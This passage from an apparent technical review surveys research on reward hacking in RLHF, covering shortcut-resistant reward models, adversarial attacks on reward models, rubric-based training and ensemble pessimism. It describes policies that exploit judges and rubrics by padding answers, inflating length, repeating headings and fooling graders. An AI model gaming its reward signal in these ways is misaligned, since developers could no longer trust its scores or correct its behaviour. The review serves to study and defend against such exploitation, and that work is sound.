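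*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its RLHF experiments, which compare ordinary reward models with ones trained to resist manipulated text. Before each run, the starting policy answers all the training prompts. The researchers calculate the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores on these answers and use these to normalise its rewards throughout training. This puts the reward models on the same scale at the start, so an initial difference in scale cannot be mistaken for a difference in robustness. The researchers also run the comparison with two KL coefficients, 0.01 and 0.02.

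## Experiments on shortcuts, language-model judges and rubrics

Bounding a reward model's scores does not correct its errors, many of which come from the preference data. Preferred answers tend to be longer, use headings and bullet points, apologise politely and sound confident, so a reward model that rewards these features predicts people's choices fairly well. Researchers call such features shortcuts. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also lists flattery, particular concepts and demographic cues as known shortcuts.

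Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can be 80% accurate just by counting words. They also show that if a shortcut always accompanies real quality, the data cannot be used to tell whether people were responding to the shortcut or the quality, even with more comparisons of the same kind.

### Data in which the shortcut stops working

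*RRM* makes new comparisons from responses already in the dataset. For each comparison, it draws two others at random, which gives two responses written for the current prompt and four written for other prompts. These six responses form 14 new pairs. Eight of them match an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and RRM marks the on-topic response as preferred. The other six contain only off-topic responses, and RRM marks them as ties.

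Length doesn't predict the winner in the new pairs. The on-topic response and its opponent can each be a preferred or a rejected answer, so the longer response wins half the time on average. If a developer used all the pairs, choosing the longer response would pick the winner in 80% of the original comparisons but only 53% of all comparisons with a winner. The ties also discourage a bonus for length, because they pair long and short responses that should score the same.

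However, none of the new pairs contains two on-topic answers. A flexible reward model could fit all the data by checking the topic first and counting words only when both answers are on topic.

RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues then trained one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with the RRM version. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with the RRM version, a large difference for a modest gain in accuracy. But they trained both policies with direct preference optimisation, which they chose to make the evaluation stable, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about online training, in which a policy can keep finding whatever shortcuts remain.

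*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds a kind of pair that RRM lacks. Its method, CROME, distinguishes attributes that make an answer better, such as accuracy, from spurious ones, such as formatting. A language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one real attribute, and the better version is labeled as preferred. Other pairs differ only in spurious attributes and are labeled as ties. This works only if the language model changes one attribute at a time. If its more accurate rewrites are also longer, the reward model can still learn to favor length. The main tests were benchmark accuracy and best-of-n sampling, neither of which involves training a policy.

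### Training on responses that fool the reward model

RRM and CROME don't look for the mistakes that a particular reward model makes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for them automatically. They train a separate policy, the adversary, to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. As long as the target's score beats the starting policy's average for that prompt, the adversary earns

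target's score − λ · second model's score,

with λ typically above 1. Below that average, it earns the target's score minus a large constant. With λ = 2, a response that scores 2.0 and 1.5 earns −1.0, while one that scores 0.8 and −1.5 earns 3.8. The adversary therefore learns to find responses on which the two models disagree, even if the target gives other responses higher scores.

The researchers kept the responses with the most extreme disagreement and paired each with an above-average response from the starting policy. They marked the adversary's response as rejected without human review. They then added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

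The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading public reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of these models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

Ordinary training seldom exposes reward-model errors this large. In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues looked for responses that scored above average with the target reward model but more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold model. The adversary, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RLOO, produced one for every test prompt. A policy trained on the target's scores for three times the optimal number of steps produced one for only 1.3% of prompts. Swapping in answers to other prompts, as RRM does, never produced one. RRM's off-topic losing responses may therefore add little to a reward model's training, in which case most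 of the benefit would have to come from the ties.

The examples the adversary finds are very different from ordinary reward hacking, so resistance to the attack does not guarantee a stable run. Bukharin and colleagues write that the only reliable measure of robustness known so far is how long a policy can train before reward hacking appears. By that measure the method worked, since RLHF could continue for about three times as many steps with the adversarially trained reward models as with conventional ones. The extra training data came from attacks made before the run, whereas other researchers retrain the reward model on exploits that a policy discovers during the run.

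The second reward model was useful mainly for finding extreme cases. The adversary's measure of disagreement had a correlation with the gold reward of −0.05 on the starting policy's responses and −0.70 on the adversary's responses.

### Discarding information inside the reward model

An ordinary reward model can use any detail of a response that helps it fit the data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, make every detail costly. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses a response into a list of numbers and adds random noise to each. A small network calculates the score from the noisy list. The training loss includes the usual penalty for wrong predictions and a charge for information, which is the KL divergence between each number's distribution and a standard normal distribution. A number that is pure noise costs nothing, while one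 with mean μ and standard deviation σ costs

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

which is about 3.8 for μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. InfoRM therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the cost.

This should remove details that fit particular training examples by chance. Miao and colleagues expect it to also remove shortcuts such as length, but that is less certain, because length does predict people's choices in the data and the benefit of keeping it may outweigh the penalty.

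A second safeguard, added later, acts while the policy trains. Before the run, InfoRM computes its lists of numbers for the starting policy's responses. During the run, the safeguard subtracts from each reward a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new response's list lies from the average of those lists in units of their usual spread. A shift of 2 counts as a distance of 4 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but as 1 where it is 2. Unlike the usual KL penalty, which discourages any change in the probabilities of words, this penalty lets the policy use quite different words as long as the response's list stays close to those of the starting policy's responses.

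Miao and colleagues trained four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO. Throughout training, GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the starting policies. With an ordinary reward model and no penalty, the win rate fell markedly late in training. With InfoRM, it did not show this drop on helpfulness prompts but still declined late on harmlessness prompts. The distance penalty largely prevented that decline. These results measure stability directly, though they rely on GPT-4's judgments rather than people's.

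The next table shows GPT-4's verdicts for the Qwen2.5-7B policies. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won, then the percentage it lost.

| Opponent's training | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness | InfoRM with distance penalty, helpfulness | InfoRM with distance penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 71.1, 13.4 | 69.7, 5.9 | 73.9, 10.4 | 77.1, 4.3 |
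| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 62.1, 14.7 | 29.7, 37.8 | 64.8, 11.3 | 33.9, 27.1 |

On harmlessness prompts, adding a simple KL penalty was enough for the ordinary reward model to beat InfoRM. InfoRM beat two of the other three policies and was slightly behind the third. InfoRM's advantage is clearer on helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty seems to have held the policy back.

On fixed data, InfoRM was about as accurate as the ordinary reward model. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary model, and it was slightly less accurate on held-out comparisons from the training datasets. From these figures alone, a developer would have had little reason to expect such a difference in training.

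Miao and colleagues also propose using the share of responses with unusual lists to detect reward hacking. This share rose sharply in the runs that went wrong. A low share is weaker evidence that the distance penalty works, because the penalty directly reduces the distance used to calculate the share.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tries to repair a finished reward model instead. Small changes that preserve meaning, such as a paraphrase or an added sentence of reassurance, can reverse the reward model's preference between two answers. The paper applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features become unusually active on the altered texts. Suppressing them, or training a small correction on top of the features, substantially reduced wrong preferences on benchmarks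 for harmlessness and hallucination. These results come from fixed data. The method finds bad features by comparing original texts with altered ones, so it could miss a feature that a policy exploits if none of the chosen alterations activates it.

### Reward models that write out their judgements

A reward model that outputs only a number doesn't show which features it rewards. A language-model judge can write out its reasoning before scoring an answer, or check the answer against a rubric. Many developers hope this makes judges harder to exploit.

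Experiments suggest that using judges that reason does not prevent reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, describes experiments in which policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size tested. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge too, but only because they had learned to write answers that fooled it. One such policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a standard benchmark.

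A judge can do better if it has a reference answer to compare a response with. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, describes a hybrid reward system in which verifiers score tasks with checkable answers and a generative reward model compares other responses with a reference answer. The verifiers resisted reward hacking best. The generative reward model came next when its reference was a correct answer, and did worst when the reference was only the best of several responses from the supervised model. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar effect for rubrics, lists of criteria for grading a response. Policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

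### The case for explicit criteria

In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own criteria, such as "mentions the main side effects". A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that people can read such a reward and control what it encourages. *Chasing the Tail* adds that rubrics can draw on excellent answers by other models without rewarding those models' stylistic quirks, and reports substantially less overoptimisation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training with a checklist judge produced better policies than training with specialised reward models, even though the reward models were more accurate on RewardBench.

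In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training a policy on rubrics for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for five epochs on medical or science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. For reference, three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

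Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three reference models rejected it.

| Verifier and subject | Agreement with the reference models before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
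| Strong, medical | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, the weak medical verifier wrongly accepted a criterion in only about 10% of its judgements. Its errors made up a much larger share of the new credits because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Part of the rise may have occurred because the policy had run out of real improvements. But the policy's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score rose until the end of the run. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrong credits under the weak verifier.

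The verifiers wrongly gave credit when they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required point. Each kind of error made up about a third of the wrong credits. The verifiers accepted partial answers despite explicit instructions to reject a criterion if any part was missing. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

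Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak in the reference reward without the reference models. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of that peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

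### Following the letter of a rubric

Even an accurate verifier checks only the criteria in its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reference models to compare the strongly verified medical policy with the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the same judges made both comparisons, their reading of individual criteria can't explain the reversal.

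On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. Language-model judges often favour long answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, so a bias towards length is unlikely to explain these scores.

The contents of the rubrics suggest a better explanation. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while its share of the second kind fell slightly from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, a paragraph that satisfies one more of them adds 0.1 to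 the reward, and a false statement in that paragraph does not lower the reward unless another criterion covers it.

This explanation rests on correlations, because nobody reran the training with a more balanced rubric. The rising HealthBench score with the strong verifier may also reflect some of the same padding. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, with about 76% of the weight on criteria that reward including things, and judges without a rubric preferred the original model there too.

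The strong verifier still cut the loss in overall quality compared with the weak one, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical prompts and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train against an ordinary learned reward model, so they can't tell whether rubrics are easier or harder to exploit than a single score. Their results show that explicit criteria don't prevent exploitation, though the criteria make it much easier to find out what went wrong.

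### Changing or repairing the rubric

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. Many criteria, such as "well organised", also recur across prompts, so a single template can earn credit on many prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

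Dropping half the criteria at random adds noise to the push on a response but does not change its average direction, at least before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The noise is larger when a response's lead comes from a single criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by four points, one through a single criterion worth four and the other through four criteria worth one each. After dropout both lead by two points on average, but the first response's lead is either zero or four, a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they present it as an intuition, since noise with an average of zero should cancel out over enough steps.

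They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, gave the gold scores on separate benchmarks. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Overclaimed" is the percentage of criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected.

| Subject and share of criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 | Overclaimed, steps 400–600 |
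|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical, about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medical, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science, about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Without dropout, the medical gold score peaked around step 240 and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. Dropout barely changed the peak but reduced the decline. On science prompts, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Late in the ordinary science run, every response reached the length limit, and many consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

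Dropping related criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, which could leave a near-duplicate that still rewarded the same trick. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differ, did worse than the plain rubric. Each condition had only one run, so the small differences on medical prompts could be chance. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes.

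Developers can also repair a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. The same model, prompted separately for each role, then confirms that the answer is bad and revises the rubric so that the answer fails. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer that placed Paris in Asia received full marks because the only criterion was naming the capital of France.

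The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy was 72.8% when answers were still written, but not to fool the rubric, so deliberately looking for failures accounts for much of the gain. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, which is evidence of better training results but does not show how long training stays stable.

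### Which errors a policy finds

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in rubric judges to study when policies discover them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in experiments of this kind, policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

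*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes a way to predict, before training, which exploit will appear first. Its judges compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, and some accept responses with no mathematical content, such as a bare claim of correctness. A policy can learn such a pattern only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. The paper defines a pattern's exposure as the probability that the policy produces it, multiplied by the probability that the judge accepts it and by the number of responses per step. The figures below are invented, except for the 256 responses per step.

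| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | How often the judge accepts it | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
| B | 0.4% | 95% | 1.0 |
| C | 5% | 3% | 0.4 |

Pattern A should take over first because it receives six times as many rewards at the start, although an audit of the judge alone would single out pattern B.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in 36 main runs against seven judges, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the judge accepted it more often than any other pattern in only six. In one comparison, the more accurate judge was exploited more often. It had 97.9% accuracy on a fixed set and was exploited with all three starting policies, while the judge it was built from had 93.3% accuracy and was exploited with only one. The more accurate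 judge accepted the relevant patterns more often.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On a hard problem, a response that exploits the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which is 1.87 when q is 20% and 0.70 when q is 64%.

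The policy almost never produced the patterns by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that included them. The patterns appeared in about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and in only 3% to 3.8% in six further runs. Exposure again predicted the first exploit in all six. The study covers one small policy and 14 known patterns, so a larger policy might find flaws that it did not measure.

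Exposure also predicts only the start of a run. In several runs, the first pattern later gave way to a second that the judge accepted more often. When the researchers blocked the leading pattern in two runs, another replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

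## Experiments on uncertainty and calibration

The remedies so far are meant to remove a reward model's errors or limit the damage they do. Another approach is to estimate how reliable each score is, so that the policy could learn mainly from the reliable ones. Researchers often call a reward model that provides such estimates "calibrated", but they use the word for three different properties, only one of which concerns the reliability of individual scores.

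### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Calibration usually means that predicted preferences match observed rates. If a reward model gives one answer an 80% chance of winning in each of 1,000 comparisons, people should prefer that answer in about 800 of them. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates, weighting each group by its size. Suppose 600 predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time, but 400 predictions of 90% come true only 80% of the time. The error is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

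A reward model can have a low calibration error without being useful. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, counts each pair of answers in both orders, so the first answer is the preferred one exactly half the time. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50% for every pair and have a calibration error of exactly zero, but a policy could learn nothing from it.

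The word can also mean that scores are comparable across prompts, so that a 4 for a cooking answer represents the same quality as a 4 for a programming answer. Bradley–Terry training does not ensure this, because it leaves a separate constant free for each prompt. With a single reward model, the constants do not affect the optimal policy, but they cause trouble when developers combine several reward models, as in this example with two answers:

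| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 5 | 4 |
| Second reward model | −5 | −3 |
| Lower of the two scores | −5 | −3 |

The second reward model's scores are lower only because its constant for this prompt is lower, so taking the lower score discards the first reward model's scores completely. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every reward model's scores towards the same centre.

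The third meaning of calibration concerns error bars. The reward model gives a score and a range, and the range should be wide where the score is likely to be far off. A policy needs this property to discount unreliable scores. *RewardUQ* tests it by checking whether observed preference rates fall outside the predicted bounds. Very wide bounds would always pass, so the paper also counts how often the ranges for two answers do not overlap, and how often the reward model is right in those cases.

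*RewardUQ* compared four methods on Qwen3 models and on Skywork reward models, which another team had built by training Qwen3 models on about 26 million comparisons. No method was consistently best. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and methods that train only a small component on top of a fixed model did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. In the detailed calibration tests, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 and errors on the bounds below 0.01. These results come from fixed comparisons. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether better uncertainty estimates make training more stable.

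### Why rescaling the scores is not enough

When a reward model scores one answer three points above another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher-scoring answer a 95% chance of being preferred. If such answers are preferred only 82% of the time, the model is overconfident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same constant. Dividing by 2 reduces the three-point lead to 1.5 points, which corresponds to the correct 82%. This lowers the calibration error without changing the ranking of the answers.

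In the KL-penalised objective, dividing the scores by a constant c gives

E[r/c] − β · KL = (1/c) · (E[r] − cβ · KL).

The factor 1/c in front does not change which policy is best, so dividing the scores by c has the same effect as multiplying β by c. The effect can be large. In the earlier example of a rare response that the reward model overrated by one point, either halving all the scores at β = 0.1 or keeping the overconfident scores and doubling β to 0.2 would reduce the response's share of the optimal policy's output from 69% to 1.5%.

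In GRPO, the division changes nothing, because the normalised advantages stay the same and β multiplies a separate term.

If a PPO run becomes steadier after temperature scaling, the likely reason is that the KL penalty is now stronger relative to the scores. Calibration can do more only if it changes some scores more than others, for example by lowering an unreliable score of 4 to 1 while leaving a reliable 3 unchanged.

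### Combining an ensemble's scores

The most common way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Developers can then combine the scores into one reward by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean. The last two are forms of pessimism, because they lower the reward where the models disagree.

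Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an opponent who can shift the distribution of an answer's possible scores towards lower values but must pay β for each unit of KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The lowest total of expected score and payment that the opponent can reach is

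−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average E runs over the ensemble's scores. A very large β makes any shift too expensive, which leaves the mean. As β approaches zero, shifting costs nothing and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of the ten members of an ensemble give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the variance is 2.56. At β = 1, the average of exp(−r) is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.586, and minus its logarithm is −0.46, so the two low scores are enough to make the combined score slightly negative.

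| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

With a small β, the variance rule gives the answer a reward far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the variance rule as a default, because small ensembles provide too little information for the full formula. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

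Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the opponent as for the KL penalty, which fixes λ at 1/(2β), so it needs no tuning. This is convenient, but they acknowledge that the two values need not be equal. The resulting pessimism can be extreme. An early experiment with ensembles used a λ of 0.1 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives a λ of 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may have been compensating for variances that did not match the real errors. Their paper contains no training runs, so it doesn't show which value works better.

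Pessimism is also an assumption and does not follow from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same objective, with no opponent, gives +β · log E[exp(r/β)], which would raise the reward in the example from 1.2 to 1.78.

The variance rule also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving all the scores halves the mean but divides the variance by four, so the same λ imposes a weaker penalty relative to the scores. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this.

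A penalty that lowers the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount has no effect, because the policy learns only from differences between those rewards. An uncertainty penalty can therefore discourage the first few unfamiliar answers, but it cancels out once all of the policy's answers are equally unfamiliar. It cancels exactly in GRPO, and in PPO it cancels once the baseline has adjusted.

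### The first tests of ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in RLHF. It used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models, mainly with 44 million parameters. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

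With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final gold reward, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy, because one member with a high enough score can raise the average.

The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps and measured stability directly. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent the rest, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold reward was clearly lower. This may be the paper's most useful practical result, because it means pessimism let the policy move further before the reward became misleading.

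Coste and colleagues also measured how much the ensemble's members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy was evidently moving towards answers on which the members disagreed, and the penalty limited this. Four or five members worked better than three. Ensembles still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

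These conditions were favourable for an ensemble. Randomly reversed labels have no consistent direction, so the errors they cause probably differ more between ensemble members than errors caused by people's shared habits do.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on data from people and found much clearer limits. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they trained five T5 language models from scratch that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and factually consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

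The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the reward models disagreed about which answers were best. On dialogue and Reddit summaries, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest score to different answers among 16 candidates more than half the time. Disagreement grew during PPO, especially with a weak KL penalty. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore did not predict how differently the reward models would behave in training.

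Reward models that shared their pretraining gave more similar scores, including to answers that models with different pretraining scored poorly. This makes them less useful as checks on each other. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the average single reward model produced a win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble that shared its pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining reached 90%. However, few developers could afford separate pretraining for large models. Bai and colleagues had earlier compared two reward models trained on separate halves of the data. Both came from the same pretraining data, so the gap between them may have understated the reward hacking.

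In the PPO runs, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most with single reward models, still often with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. A PaLM 2 judge without access to the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. The mean, median and other rules for combining an ensemble's scores performed similarly, except for the minimum, which was generally worse.

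Some exploits worked against every member of the ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after PPO roughly half of the policy's answers did, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. Policies trained on Reddit summaries wrote summaries about twice as long and copied more from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote very short summaries and left out numbers, which leaves fewer details that could be marked as inconsistent.

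Disagreement between reward models does not reveal an error that they all share. Suppose each of five reward models scores answers with lists one point too high and also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.22 but leaves the one-point bonus intact. Taking the minimum lowers the scores of answers with and without lists by the same 0.58 points on average, so answers with lists keep the full bonus. Because all five models add the same bonus, it does not affect the variance of their scores.

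*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about ensembles of reward models. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy optimised against it approaches that of a policy optimised against the gold reward, provided the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share errors, reward hacking remains however large the ensemble is.

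Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the border between good and bad but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They recommend methods that account for distance from the training data. Miao and colleagues use one such method, a penalty on unusual responses, and show that it can be interpreted as pessimism. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of the numbers their reward model computes for a response, but the model has learned slightly wrong weights. If its typical error on the starting policy's responses is √B, its error on a new response is at most √B times that response's Mahalanobis distance. With a typical error of 0.5 and a distance of 6, true quality could be up to three points below the score.

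This penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it can lower the score of an exploit that every model in an ensemble overrates. But the bound assumes that the reward model's activations contain everything relevant to quality. A false claim in a familiar style might produce ordinary activations and escape the penalty.

### One reward model with several heads

Training separate reward models is costly, so some researchers attach several scoring layers, or heads, to one shared network. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, used five heads, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the score. The main reward comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation. The policy then maximises

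w · (objective under the main reward) + (1 − w) · (objective under the worst-case reward),

so w = 1 is ordinary RLHF and w = 0 is fully pessimistic.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO for 800 steps at six values of w and measured accuracy on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading. After 800 steps, average accuracy was 2.42% higher than with ordinary RLHF when w was 0.4 and 2.03% higher when w was 0.6, up from 0.99% and 1.40% at step 200. On some benchmarks, including the GSM8K math problems, the ordinary RLHF policy got worse between steps 200 and 800.

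The growing gap is evidence that pessimism slows deterioration during training. But the benchmarks mostly test abilities that the policy had before RLHF, not whether people would prefer its answers. A policy that changed less would also tend to keep those abilities.

Yan and colleagues also compared training on the lowest of the five scores with training on the highest, and the lowest did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. On some tasks, the policy trained on the lowest score improved more slowly at first, but it kept improving, while the policy trained on the highest score gradually got worse. Training on the mean gave results in between, which also tended to decline after 800 steps. Yan and colleagues suggest that missing one good answer does a policy little harm because most prompts have several, while pursuing a bad answer can make it much worse.

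In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the heads' scores with random numbers for 200 steps. Performance fell most with random rewards, less with the minimum of the random rewards, and least with a constant reward. They take this as support for using the minimum, but the scale of the rewards explains it just as well. The minimum of five standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single number, so the policy received weaker noise. By this reasoning, the mean of the five would have hurt performance even less, because its standard deviation is only 0.45.

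### Stability across repeated runs

Most of these experiments follow a few runs over time, but Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much the final result varies across repeated runs. For each of seven combinations of policy and scorer, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-aware version. The variance-aware version does not change the reward. It multiplies each response's KL penalty by the variance of its score, so the policy can move more freely towards responses with reliable scores but must stay closer to the reference policy when scores are unreliable.

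For GPT-2, the variance came from an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward. For the other policies, a language model gave each response a range of plausible scores. The table shows four of the seven combinations.

| Policy and scorer | Mean true reward, ordinary and variance-aware | Ordinary runs that ended below the reference policy | Variance-aware runs that did |
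|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 0.31, 0.34 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09, 33.06 | 36% | 7% |
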